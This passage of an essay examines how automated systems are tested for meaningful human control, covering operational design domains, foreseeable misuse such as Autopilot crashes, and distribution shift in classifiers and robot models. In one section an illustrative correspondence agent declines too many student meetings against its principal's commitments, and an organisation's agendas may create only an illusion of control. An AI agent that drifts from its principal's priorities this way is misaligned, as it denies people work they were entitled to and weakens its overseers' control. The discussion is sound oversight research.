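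Under shared control, the drivers reacted sooner, applied a lower maximum force to the wheel, left more time before a possible collision and intervened more often. George and colleagues had predicted these four differences and four others that they didn't find. The results for reactions and interventions are a little hard to interpret because the researchers identified a driver's intervention differently in the two modes. Drivers also tended to rate shared control higher for control, cooperation, safety and trust, although this analysis was exploratory. Ratings for responsibility were high in both modes and did not differ significantly.

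George and colleagues also predicted 15 links between the ratings and what the drivers did, but confirmed only one: the more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt understood by the car. The car was following a recorded path, so it did not actually understand any of the drivers. Another link was significant but the opposite of what they had predicted, with drivers who reacted later feeling more in control. A driver's feeling of control is therefore weak evidence of actual control.

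The study had few drivers, all from one university community, so it is mainly a trial of the method, as George and colleagues say. But it illustrates why a list of road and weather conditions isn't enough. A tester also has to specify how the driver and the machine share the work and what the driver is doing at the time, as with the man reading his phone at the crossing.

### Narrowing the domain until the system passes

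According to guidance from the University of York, a manufacturer that can't show its vehicle is safe enough under the conditions it has defined may need to restrict those conditions further. This is good engineering, since a company that finds its minibus unreliable in heavy rain should not run it in that weather. But a system can pass almost any test if its conditions are narrow enough, and ISO leaves it to the manufacturer to set them.

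Narrowing the domain makes people safer only if the vehicle stays inside it. A company that excludes heavy rain gains control, as the planners did with their separate lane, if the minibus stops running in heavy rain. If the exclusion exists only in the manual and the minibus keeps driving, the test result improves without giving the company any more control.

ISO distinguishes the ODD, which describes the product, from the *target operational domain*, which is the set of real conditions in which people expect the vehicle to work. Suppose the town wants its minibus to run 16 hours a day, or 5,840 hours a year, and heavy rain, ice and radio failures put it outside its ODD for 280 of those hours, or about 5 per cent. If the manufacturer also excludes darkness and light rain, the excluded hours might rise to 2,500, or 43 per cent. The minibus could pass every test inside its ODD in both cases,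 so the town also needs to know how much of its service the ODD covers.

ISO allows a city council to write its own operational design domain into the specification for a service it wants to buy. The company then has to meet conditions it didn't choose. This is a better safeguard than asking the company to be less selective, though a council in a hurry to open the service could write an undemanding specification.

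### Leaving the domain

A vehicle can stay inside its domain only if something detects the boundary. ISO therefore expects an automated system to compare the current conditions with its ODD while it drives. It can get this comparison wrong in two ways:

| Actual conditions | What the system detects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Inside | It drives normally |
| Inside the ODD | Outside | It stops or hands over unnecessarily |
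| Outside the ODD | Outside | It stops or hands over |
| Outside the ODD | Inside | It drives on in conditions it can't handle |

A test that stops at the design conditions covers only the first two rows. Suppose the rain gauge on the minibus is partly blocked and shows 2 mm an hour when 6 mm is falling. The minibus carries on at 25 km/h as if the rain were light. The most dangerous case is in the last row, and a tester can find it only by creating conditions outside the ODD.

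Reaching the boundary can be dangerous even when the system detects it. A Level 3 car that is about to leave its ODD prompts the person in the driving seat to take over and keeps driving while it waits for a response. Under UN Regulation 157, if the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it starts slowing to a stop. At 130 km/h it travels about 360 metres in that time. The car can give an early prompt if the boundary is predictable, such as the end of a motorway, but not if it arises without warning, such as a sudden loss of the radio link.

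*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* notes that an automated system may temporarily operate outside its operational design domain (ODD) while bringing itself to a safe stop. So a vehicle working as designed will sometimes drive itself outside its ODD. ISO therefore says that testing should cover correct operation inside the ODD, crossings of its boundary, and responses outside it, such as refusing to switch on. Testing for that refusal cannot fully solve the problem of drivers trying to use the system outside its ODD.

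The scenarios therefore have to extend beyond the boundary, but that doesn't mean they have to include everything outside it. One sensible limit is the distance the vehicle can travel before it has stopped or someone else is in control. ISO mentions that a manufacturer might define a boundary as up to two minutes of heavy rain. At 25 km/h, the minibus covers about 830 metres in two minutes, so the company would have to show that the minibus can drive that far safely in heavy rain and then stop, but not that it could complete its whole route in a storm. This limit works only if the vehicle reliably detects that it has left the domain, because otherwise it might keep driving for hours.

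### What would limit a general-purpose agent?

A minibus has a route, but an AI agent that reads messages, uses software and plans its own steps may have nothing comparable. Weather and road types don't describe its surroundings, and a list of permitted programs would reveal little about what it might do with them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose that the person who delegates work to an agent should write a "normative agenda" before it starts. The agenda covers:

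- the purposes the agent should pursue, and which come first if they conflict
- what it may and may not do, including which tools and data it may use
- the values and commitments it should consider when the rules don't settle a case
- the conditions under which it must stop and ask a human

This is closer to a moral ODD than to an ordinary one, since it mostly specifies what the agent ought to do. Baum and colleagues call the conditions for asking a human "escalation triggers". These resemble the boundary where a car hands over to its driver, and might include high stakes, an unfamiliar kind of request or too much uncertainty. The problem with the blocked rain gauge arises here too, because an agent that doesn't recognise a request as unfamiliar won't ask anyone about it.

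Baum and colleagues use the example of an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It deals with dozens of messages an hour, so she can't approve each one without losing the benefit of having it. Each time it declines a meeting, there is a good reason, such as a full diary or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, and over a week the agent turns away far too many of them. She would never have agreed to this, because she thinks supervising students is an important part of her job.

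A test of single messages would miss the problem. Suppose the agent receives 100 requests in a week, 20 of them from students, and declines 15 from students and 15 from everyone else. A tester who examines the 30 refusals one at a time may find all of them reasonable. The tester would have to look at the whole week to see that the agent refused 75 per cent of the students' requests and about 19 per cent of the others. Scenarios for an agent like this have to be whole weeks of work, which are much harder to construct and vary than a scenario with a pedestrian behind a van.

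The agenda will also be incomplete. Baum and colleagues think that nobody can list all their commitments in advance, and that people discover some of them only by seeing an agent violate them. They therefore expect the head of the group to repeatedly inspect what the agent has done and revise the agenda. An ODD may also change during development, but a manufacturer can keep it fixed during a test. If the agenda changes every month, the tester has to work out each time how much of the earlier evidence still holds, as after a software update.

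When something goes wrong, Baum and colleagues look for the stage that failed. The person may have written a poor agenda, the system may have been unable to represent it, the agent may not have followed it, or nobody may have checked the results. The head of the group is answerable for a poor agenda and usually for unchecked results, and the provider is answerable for the other two failures. The head must also account for harm that her role required her to guard against, even if her agenda was reasonable and she couldn't have foreseen what happened. She may not be to blame, but it isn't enough for her to say that the situation wasn't on her list.

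One objection is that an organisation could create an illusion of control by producing written agendas and inspection records that don't affect what its agents do. Baum and colleagues admit that their proposal makes this easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. A tester can check for it by changing only the agenda. If the head of the group adds that unpublished drafts must stay within the group, the agent should stop forwarding them to outside colleagues who ask. If it still forwards them, it isn't tracking the agenda. Baum and colleagues conclude that where no available system can meet their requirements, people should postpone using agents for high-risk work.

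## Must the test include foreseeable misuse?

Listing the conditions a machine is designed for helps people control it only if they stay within those conditions, and some predictably won't. A driver may switch on motorway automation on a country lane, or read his messages because the car has steered well for an hour. If the test leaves out such drivers, a car can pass even though only people who always follow the manual can control it. But including them means a manufacturer can fail because of how someone else used its product.

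### What European law asks of providers

The European Union's AI Act, a law from 2024, calls such behaviour reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 3 defines this as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but can be expected from how people behave or how other systems interact with it. The company that develops the system and puts it on the market sets the intended purpose through its instructions, technical documents and advertising. A company that advertises its car with a film of a driver resting his hands in his lap may therefore find it harder to call driving with hands off the wheel misuse.

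Article 9 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. They must keep the evaluation up to date throughout the system's life. According to Recital 65, one of the explanatory passages at the head of the Act, foreseeable misuse includes uses that the instructions don't cover but that one can reasonably expect. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information.

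The rules on testing are narrower, requiring tests to show that the system performs consistently for its *intended* purpose. But the tests must also show that the system meets the neighbouring requirements, including Article 14, under which human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks in foreseeable misuse too. A provider can hardly show that oversight works with an inattentive overseer if it has only tried attentive ones. It is therefore hard to argue that a provider must think about a sleeping operator but needn't run a test with one.

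Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt unless their designs change significantly. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by that update.

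Articles 9 and 14 don't apply directly to road vehicles, but the EU has to take their requirements into account when it writes its vehicle rules.

### How car engineers treat misuse

Car engineers already have a standard for the "safety of the intended functionality", ISO 21448 (2022), which covers dangers that remain when nothing has broken. A different standard covers failures such as a broken brake controller. ISO 21448 applies if a camera works perfectly but the software mistakes a white lorry for sky, because the system worked as designed but the design was inadequate.

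The standard includes reasonably foreseeable misuse and distinguishes two ways it can cause harm. Direct misuse can itself set off dangerous behaviour, as when someone switches on a motorway function in a town where it can't detect traffic lights. Indirect misuse makes it less likely that anyone will prevent harm when something else goes wrong, as when a driver is looking at his phone and isn't ready to brake when the camera fails to detect a lorry. Engineers have to look for both kinds and reduce the risk from them. They can search methodically by asking where a person might misunderstand the system, misjudge a situation or press the wrong thing.

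The standard excludes feature abuse, meaning deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use. The European definition has no such exclusion. It covers the driver whose attention drifts, the driver who uses motorway automation on a country lane, and arguably someone who uses a car's automation to run over an enemy.

These people differ in ways that matter for control. The inattentive driver is trying to do what the manufacturer asks and failing. The driver on the country lane has made a choice, though he may not know that the manual forbids it or why. The driver who wants to kill has chosen the harm itself. Some cases fall in between. In 2018 the American road-safety regulator told a company to stop selling the Autopilot Buddy, a weight that Tesla owners could fix to the steering wheel so that the car would register a hand on it. Buyers defeated a safeguard on purpose, but presumably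 none wanted to crash.

### When the machine helps to cause the lapse

The main argument for including misuse starts from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's approach of judging the human-machine system as a whole, including its operators. If a car's driver is part of the system, then his predictable lapses are part of the system's behavior, just like the camera's errors. A manufacturer that leaves them out has tested a different system, one whose driver never lapses.

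That argument is a little too broad. On this reasoning, everything a driver does, including murder, would count as the system's behaviour, and every car ever made would fail the test. Inattention is different because the machine's design affects how often it happens.

Suppose a car's software misses one hazard in every 1,000, and a driver who is watching the road catches 95 per cent of those. If drivers always watch, 5 hazards in 100,000 get past both. If drivers look elsewhere a fifth of the time, and catch nothing while they do, the number rises to 24. Now suppose the company halves the software's error rate, and drivers, who see it fail less often, start looking elsewhere half the time. The software now misses 50 hazards in 100,000. Drivers are watching the road for 25 of these and catch nearly all of them, but they miss the other 25, so about 26 get past both.

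The software has become twice as good, but the whole system has become slightly worse. A tester who assumed an attentive driver would have reported an improvement from 5 to 2.5. Nobody knows in advance that attention will fall by that much, but the example shows why a tester can't measure the software and the driver separately and then combine the results.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw a similar conclusion for cars that share the driving with a person. Designers have to find out when drivers are "in practice able and motivated to do their part", and whether it is reasonable to expect them to supervise at all. Drivers might need better training and a different licence, or they might be unable to do the job however well they are trained. Even the paid safety operator in the fatal crash at Tempe in 2018 was looking at her phone.

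### The commander who means it

People who would leave misuse out of the test can cite Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of an unlawful commander. Her weapon counts as meeting both the tracking and the tracing conditions. It ignores many features of its surroundings but responds to the ones she cares about.

There is good reason to count a weapon as under human control even when a commander uses it wickedly. Otherwise, she could defend herself by saying that nobody controlled it, when she plainly did and is to blame for what followed.

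Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy a bridge and doesn't care who is on it. A tester varies her plans and finds that the weapon goes to a different bridge if the commander picks one, and turns back if she calls off the attack. The tester then puts a crowd of civilians on the bridge, and the attack goes ahead. The weapon succeeds when judged by the commander's own reasons, since the crowd makes no difference to what she wants, but it fails about as badly as it could when judged by the reasons that the laws of war recognise.

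If the commander is part of the system, the failure belongs to the system as a whole, because commander and weapon together don't respond to the presence of civilians. The two arguments therefore reach different conclusions about her, but I don't think either is simply mistaken, because one concerns the commander's control and the other concerns the army's. A test of whether the *commander* controlled the attack doesn't need to add misuse, since her unlawful purpose is already under examination. A test of whether the *army* controlled it should include commanders like her, because an army that hands out such weapons can predict that somebody will use one unlawfully. Whether the army responds to the reasons she ignored depends on whether it has procedures that would have stopped her.

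Veluwenkamp's view that systems should track normative reasons gives a simpler result. The civilians are a reason to hold back regardless of what the commander wants, so the tracking condition fails. She remains responsible because the attack still traces back to someone who understood the weapon and knew she would answer for it. The drawback is that a person can be fully responsible for what a system does even when it isn't under meaningful human control.

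Neither version helps a manufacturer whose customers fall asleep at the wheel. The commander's weapon serves her purpose, but a car that drives into a parked fire engine doesn't serve the sleeping driver's purpose, which was to get home. The argument that the system is tracking *someone's* reasons therefore excuses the system only when someone deliberately does wrong. The driver on the country lane is a mixed case, since the car follows his instruction to steer but may not fulfill his plan to arrive alive.

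Lawmakers sometimes hold both the user and the designer responsible, even for deliberate wrongdoing. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has prohibited AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Someone who uses a system to make such material breaks the law. A provider who never intended that use also breaks the law if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider hasn't taken reasonable safety measures. According to the European Union, those measures must take account of users who foreseeably try to get round them. A provider would therefore have to test with such users in mind, but it wouldn't have to stop every expert who rebuilds the model.

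### Crashes with Tesla's Autopilot

The largest body of evidence about misuse comes from driver assistance, especially Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot controls a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and its Autosteer feature keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, which means the driver has to watch the road the whole time. For years the car checked this mainly by sensing whether the driver applied a little force to the steering wheel, and it warned drivers who didn't.

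The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating in August 2021, after several Teslas drove into emergency vehicles stopped at the roadside. It had reviewed 956 crashes when it closed the investigation in April 2024. It set aside about half because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. In 59 crashes the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of these for at least ten.

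NHTSA thought Tesla's design was partly at fault because it combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with software that would operate almost anywhere. Drivers expected more of the car than it could do, and this gap "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". The agency also compared Autopilot with similar products from other companies, in which the assistance paused while drivers adjusted the steering and resumed afterwards. Tesla drivers who adjusted the steering felt resistance and Autosteer switched off, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving.

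These figures help explain why the crashes happened. Drivers who have ten seconds to react and do nothing are not watching the road, and there were too many of them to treat each as an isolated case. The figures don't show that Autopilot is more dangerous than a human driving unaided, because they don't include how far people drove with and without it.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, though it did not accept NHTSA's analysis. The recall notice stated that Autosteer's controls might not be sufficient to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla's remedy was a software update that added more prominent alerts, extra checks when drivers switched Autosteer on, and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation, into whether the remedy worked. Updated cars had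 continued to crash, and part of the remedy required owners to opt in and was easy to reverse. Testing such a safeguard only with careful drivers would miss its weakness, because the inattentive drivers it is meant for can switch it off.

In August 2025, a Miami jury considered a crash that had happened in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 100 km/h and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's own braking. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on that kind of road and had not done enough to keep them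 attentive.

The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom denied Tesla's request for a new trial or a judgment in its favour. The jurors found both that McGee had behaved very carelessly and that Tesla should have designed for people who behave like him. Their verdict doesn't settle the philosophical question, and another jury might have chosen other percentages.

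### What drivers say about the system

It would help to know how drivers come to rely on such a system. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with Tesla owners who were trying the test version of Full Self-Driving, a more capable package than Autopilot that also needs constant supervision. Interviewers spoke to 103 drivers on Zoom, and 99 of the interviews were usable. Suryana and colleagues searched the transcripts for places where a driver mentioned a task such as braking and then, within 20 words, something about safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want.

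When accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane, drivers felt unsafe in 37 passages, and in every one the car had failed to track their reasons. They felt safe in 54 passages, but in 13 of these the car had not done what they wanted. Some of these drivers assumed that the car knew better. One had doubted that a lane was faster and was impressed when it was.

Other drivers felt safe because they could take over. One kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time, to override the car if it braked suddenly for no reason. This is sensible while the driver is watching the road, but if he looks away, he may override braking that he needs. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator. A habit that people develop to cope with one fault in a system can therefore make a lapse of attention more dangerous, and a tester who studied only the software would never discover that habit.

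Another driver felt safer because the car kept in its lane. "I don't have to pay attention to the lines on the road", the driver said, and used the spare attention to look for threats further ahead. The designers may have hoped for this, but we can't tell from an interview how often the spare attention goes to the road ahead and how often to a phone.

The study is only indirect evidence about misuse, which was not its subject. Its participants were recruited through social media and had volunteered to try unfinished software, so they were probably keener on the technology than most drivers. They may also have been more careful or more trusting. A tester could still use interviews like these to decide which lapses to test in a simulator.

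### Foreseeable by whom, and when?

After a crash, almost any misuse looks foreseeable. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured this effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked one group of people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 per cent thought it should. They gave another group the same information about the risk, told them that a flood had happened, and asked whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution. In that group, 57 per cent thought it had.

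Hindsight also affects how people describe what happened. It was easy to foresee that some driver would look away from the road, but hardly anyone would have predicted that a driver would drop his phone and reach for it with his foot on the accelerator as he approached a junction in Key Largo. People can choose the general description to blame the company or the detailed one to excuse it. The general description seems fairer here, because a designer doesn't need to know why a driver has looked away to make the car respond to it.

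Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, distinguishes harms that nobody foresaw from harms that nobody *could* have foreseen. A harm is reasonably unforeseen if the people concerned honestly didn't expect it, were not negligent, and would have tried hard to avoid it if they had expected it. Porter accepts that it is often unclear what people should have expected of a new technology. In one example, a study assistant gives a 17-year-old increasingly graphic accounts of Nazi medical experiments for an essay on the Holocaust. The developers knew that it would give a bright pupil detailed answers, but not that the answers would traumatise a pupil. Porter gives the developers the benefit of the doubt for the sake of argument. A tester who has to approve or reject a product can't do that, and would want to know whether anybody had considered how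 such answers might affect a teenager.

Porter also counts a harm as foreseen when it falls within an error rate that people knew about and accepted, even if nobody wanted it. This matters for misuse because companies can often predict how many people will lapse, but not which ones. If 100,000 cars each make 500 automated journeys a year, and the driver falls asleep on one journey in 100,000, the company can expect about 500 sleeping drivers a year, so it should not be surprised by any one of them.

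The company that sells the cars can usually predict misuse better than its customers can. A driver knows his own habits, but a manufacturer that collects data from its whole fleet can see how long people keep their hands off the wheel and on which roads. It should foresee at least what a competent company with the same data would. A firm with twenty vehicles knows less about its users, although it can read about other firms' accidents.

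What a company should foresee also changes with time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. So the general problem was well known before anyone sold a self-steering car. The problem with Autopilot in particular was on record by September 2017, when the US National Transportation Safety Board completed its investigation of the fatal Tesla crash of 2016. The board recommended that Tesla and other manufacturers restrict their automation to the conditions they had designed it for, and find better ways of sensing whether drivers were paying attention. So we can think, without relying on hindsight, that Tesla could have foreseen inattention on an unsuitable road in April 2019.

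Misuse that becomes foreseeable only after the sale also counts. Tesla, for example, can act on what it learns years after selling a car because it can send the car new software. Article 9 of the AI Act similarly requires providers to evaluate risks revealed by data from systems already in use.

Testers can reduce hindsight bias by asking people to list likely misuses, with rough frequencies, before the product goes on sale. After a crash, an investigator can show the design documents to experts who don't know what happened and ask them what they would expect to go wrong. If several of them mention drivers reaching for their phones, the company should have foreseen it too. Some hindsight bias will remain, because experts who receive a file from an accident investigator will guess that there has been an accident.

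### Designers and users

Including foreseeable misuse makes the test harder for designers to pass. A car whose software copes with every road in its domain can fail because it doesn't detect that the driver is asleep, or because it lets him switch on the automation where it can't cope. The designers can respond by changing the car, for example by adding a camera that tracks the driver's eyes or a map that limits where the automation will start. They can also argue, sometimes correctly, that no reasonable design would have helped. For example, alarms that go off every few seconds would keep drivers awake, but many drivers would disable them or stop using a feature that made them safer.

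A failed test doesn't by itself show that the designers are to blame. According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, someone is to blame for a harm only if she is a moral agent, had causal control over it, and knew or should have known about it. A designer who had no way of knowing how people would misuse a new product has an excuse. Porter would still say that the people who decided to delegate the task to the machine, including those who designed, approved and used it, must answer for the harm. Whether they also deserve blame depends on whether they were negligent, considered the moral side of the risk as well as its size, and had a purpose that justified taking it. Her argument doesn't cover users who knowingly go against the engineers' intentions.

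Including foreseeable misuse in the test changes much less for users. The driver who nods off has no control at that moment, but he may have felt tired an hour earlier and driven on. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call blame for such earlier choices indirect blame, and it can apply to him and to the designers at once. Blame isn't a fixed amount, unlike the damages that a jury divides by percentage. McGee was no less careless just because Tesla could have designed a better car. A driver has a better excuse if the company's advertising misled him about what the car could do, or if the design wore down his attention in a way he couldn't have noticed. Whether he has such an excuse depends on what he knew and could have done, which a test of the system can't establish.

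Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that when a machine has less control than the situation requires, the people behind it must reduce the risk to an acceptable level, even if they aren't to blame for anything in the past. A manufacturer may therefore have a complete excuse for the first crash in which a driver reached for his phone and still be obliged to change the car before another such crash happens.

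## Must the test include situations unlike the training data?

Suppose the town minibus meets a carnival. It is inside its ODD because it is driving on its mapped route, among pedestrians, in daylight and dry weather. Nobody is misusing it. But some of the pedestrians are on stilts, and one is a child inside a cardboard dragon, while the software learned from pictures of people in ordinary clothes. An ODD can therefore include a situation that the system has never learned to handle.

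The carnival is a case of distribution shift because it differs from the training distribution, which is the mix of situations in the training data and how often each occurs.

### Two kinds of shift

In the simpler kind of shift, only the mix of situations changes. Suppose a driverless car misses 1 in 1,000 people on foot and 1 in 50 people in wheelchairs. In the town where its makers collected their data, 1 in 100 people crossing the road used a wheelchair, so the car missed about 12 people in 10,000. Outside a rehabilitation hospital, where 1 in 5 use one, the same car misses about 48 in 10,000. The reason to stop and the car's ability to respond to it are the same in both places, but the shift makes an existing weakness matter more. A tester could have found that weakness in the first town by reporting the results for wheelchair users separately.

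In the other kind of shift, the same feature calls for a different response. In most of a car's training videos, a person at the kerb who raises a hand is greeting a friend, and the car should drive on. A police officer who raises a hand at the scene of an accident is ordering the car to stop. A car that drives past the officer is treating the raised hand as it learned to, and more videos of greetings won't help. It is responding to the gesture and missing the reason to stop, which is that someone with authority has ordered it. This kind of shift is the harder test of the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to reasons and not to the features that usually accompany them.

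Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example from the Falklands War, which may be partly legend. As they tell it, a British naval defence system classed an Exocet missile fired by Argentina as friendly because allies normally used that type. The commanders wanted to stop enemy missiles, but the system responded to the type of missile.

The distinction between the two kinds of shift depends on how fully the situation is described. If the description includes the uniform and the wrecked cars, an officer's raised hand is a different situation from a friend's wave, and only the frequency of each has changed. So designers can sometimes turn the harder kind of shift into the easier one by giving the system more information. This doesn't help if the system already has the information but doesn't use it.

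### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, even though the whole animal was in the picture. They picked 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this deliberate fault as something that "turns out" about a program that had seemed to work.

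Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people would notice that a classifier was using snow to tell wolves from huskies. They showed ten pictures, with the classifier's answers, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right, but it mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten of the students trusted it to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The researchers then showed them the same pictures along with the parts that had most affected each answer. This time 3 students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

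Because the fault was deliberate, we can't use the example to estimate how often classifiers go wrong in this way. But it suggests that people with relevant training can look at the mistakes that reveal a fault and still not notice the fault.

The same paper has a less famous case in which nobody planned the fault. A classifier learned to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It correctly classified 94.0 per cent of posts that came from the same collection but were not in its training data, but only 57.3 per cent of web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues gathered separately. Half of those pages were on each subject, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The old collection contained clues that don't exist elsewhere, such as message headers and authors' names. The researchers removed many of these clues and trained a second version, which scored lower on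 the old collection (88.6 per cent) but higher on the new pages (69.0 per cent). Anyone who compared the two versions only on the old collection would have chosen the one that did worse on the new pages.

### How much damage can a shift do?

Suppose a set of photographs shows equal numbers of wolves and huskies, with 95 per cent of the wolves and 5 per cent of the huskies on snow. A classifier that labels every animal on snow a wolf and every other animal a husky is 95 per cent accurate on these photographs. If it is then used where half of each species is on snow, its accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

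| Picture | Share in training | Share in use | Change | Snow rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 47.5% | 25% | −22.5 points | right |
| Wolf elsewhere | 2.5% | 25% | +22.5 points | wrong |
| Husky on snow | 2.5% | 25% | +22.5 points | wrong |
| Husky elsewhere | 47.5% | 25% | −22.5 points | right |

The shares of wolves and of pictures with snow are both 50 per cent before and after. A tester who monitored only those two figures would see no change.

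The *total variation distance* is one measure of the size of the shift. It is half the sum of the changes in the shares, ignoring plus and minus signs. The sum is halved because it counts each shift twice, once as a loss for one kind of picture and once as a gain for another. Here the distance is ½ × (4 × 0.225) = 0.45. It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes that have nothing in common.

Total variation distance is also the largest difference between the two mixes in the probability of any single event. The probability that the rule gets the picture wrong rises from 0.05 to 0.50. That difference of 0.45 equals the total variation distance, so no shift of this size could raise the error rate more.

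A tester who doesn't know what mix the system will meet can calculate the worst-case error, which is the highest error rate over every distribution within a chosen distance *d* of the training distribution. If there is anything at all that the system gets wrong, the answer is simple:

worst-case error = ordinary error + *d*, up to a maximum of 100 per cent

For the snow rule, that is 15 per cent when *d* is 0.1 and 50 per cent when it is 0.45. The distance therefore determines the scenario set. At a distance of 0, the set contains only the training situations in their usual proportions, while at a distance of 1 it contains every possible mix, including one made up entirely of situations the system gets wrong. The formula provides no basis for preferring one distance to another.

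This distance differs from the closeness of possible worlds because it compares mixes of situations, not single situations. If a child in a dragon costume appears at one crossing in 1,000, the new mix is only 0.001 away from the old one, even if nothing in the training data looked like her. A mix within a small distance can therefore include very strange situations if they are rare. The car could hit every such child, and its error rate would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point.

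The formula also gives the same worst-case error for a bad rule and a better one if their ordinary error is the same. A second classifier might rely on the animal's face and fail only on the 5 per cent of pictures that don't show it. Putting huskies on snow wouldn't increase its error. But its worst-case error at a distance of 0.45 is also 50 per cent, because the new mix might contain ten times as many pictures without a visible face. To tell the two classifiers apart, the tester has to decide which kinds of change to allow as well as how much.

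Researchers often do this by dividing the pictures into groups, such as the four in the table, and reporting the accuracy for the worst group. The snow rule scores 0 per cent because it gets every husky on snow wrong. If faces are out of view equally often in all four groups, the second classifier scores 95 per cent. Worst-group accuracy is also the lowest overall accuracy that any mix of those groups could produce. It covers only the groups that researchers thought to define.

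### How recent models hold up

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) measured worst-group accuracy in 194 publicly available models that match pictures to words. In one test, the models sorted city cars from country cars in composite pictures where the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, might suggest the wrong answer. Two models each scored about 83 per cent on a standard test of image recognition, but in their worst groups of car pictures one scored 86.4 per cent and the other 31.2. Larger models had hardly any better worst-group accuracy than smaller ones, but models trained on carefully selected data did better. The largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

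More capable models had similar trouble in 2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 124 questions about real photographs with a misleading cue, such as ski poles carried by someone who is only walking. OpenAI's o3 answered 85 per cent of ordinary questions correctly but 29 per cent of these, when random guessing would have scored 41. The researchers started from GPT-4o's mistakes on nearly 56,000 questions and kept those on which such cues demonstrably misled at least one of three models. The 29 per cent therefore does not measure how often o3 failed in ordinary use, and newer models have since replaced o3.

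Robots are closer to the problem of control, because they act. Many researchers test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, noticed that LIBERO's test tasks were almost copies of its training tasks. They made new versions by changing the objects, their positions, the wording, the surroundings or the task itself. They limited how far each kind of change could go, but also set a minimum total variation distance so that no new version was a near copy of the old one. Robot models that had scored over 90 per cent fell to zero or close to it on many of the versions with moved objects or changed tasks. One model still reached for the bottle's usual place after the researchers had taken the bottle away, and still went for the salad dressing when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

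The models seemed to cope well when the researchers reworded an instruction, but Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this apparent stability to memorised movements. A model that repeats the same movements whatever the instruction would also be unaffected by rewording, so this stability doesn't show that the models were following instructions.

Results from 2026 are better, at least when only the surroundings change. One of the robot models compared in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded in 96.75 per cent of the standard LIBERO tasks and, without further training, 80.03 per cent of 10,030 altered versions. The success rate of the model in *ΔWAM* (2026) fell from 98.2 to 87.8 per cent under seven kinds of shift, including lighting, layout and sensor noise, but it was only 60.9 per cent when the camera moved.

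Models also still learn shortcuts like the one involving snow. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026), a robot model learned some tasks with one camera view and some with another. When the researchers swapped the views, the model never completed the task it was instructed to do, and it often carried out a task it had learned with that view instead.

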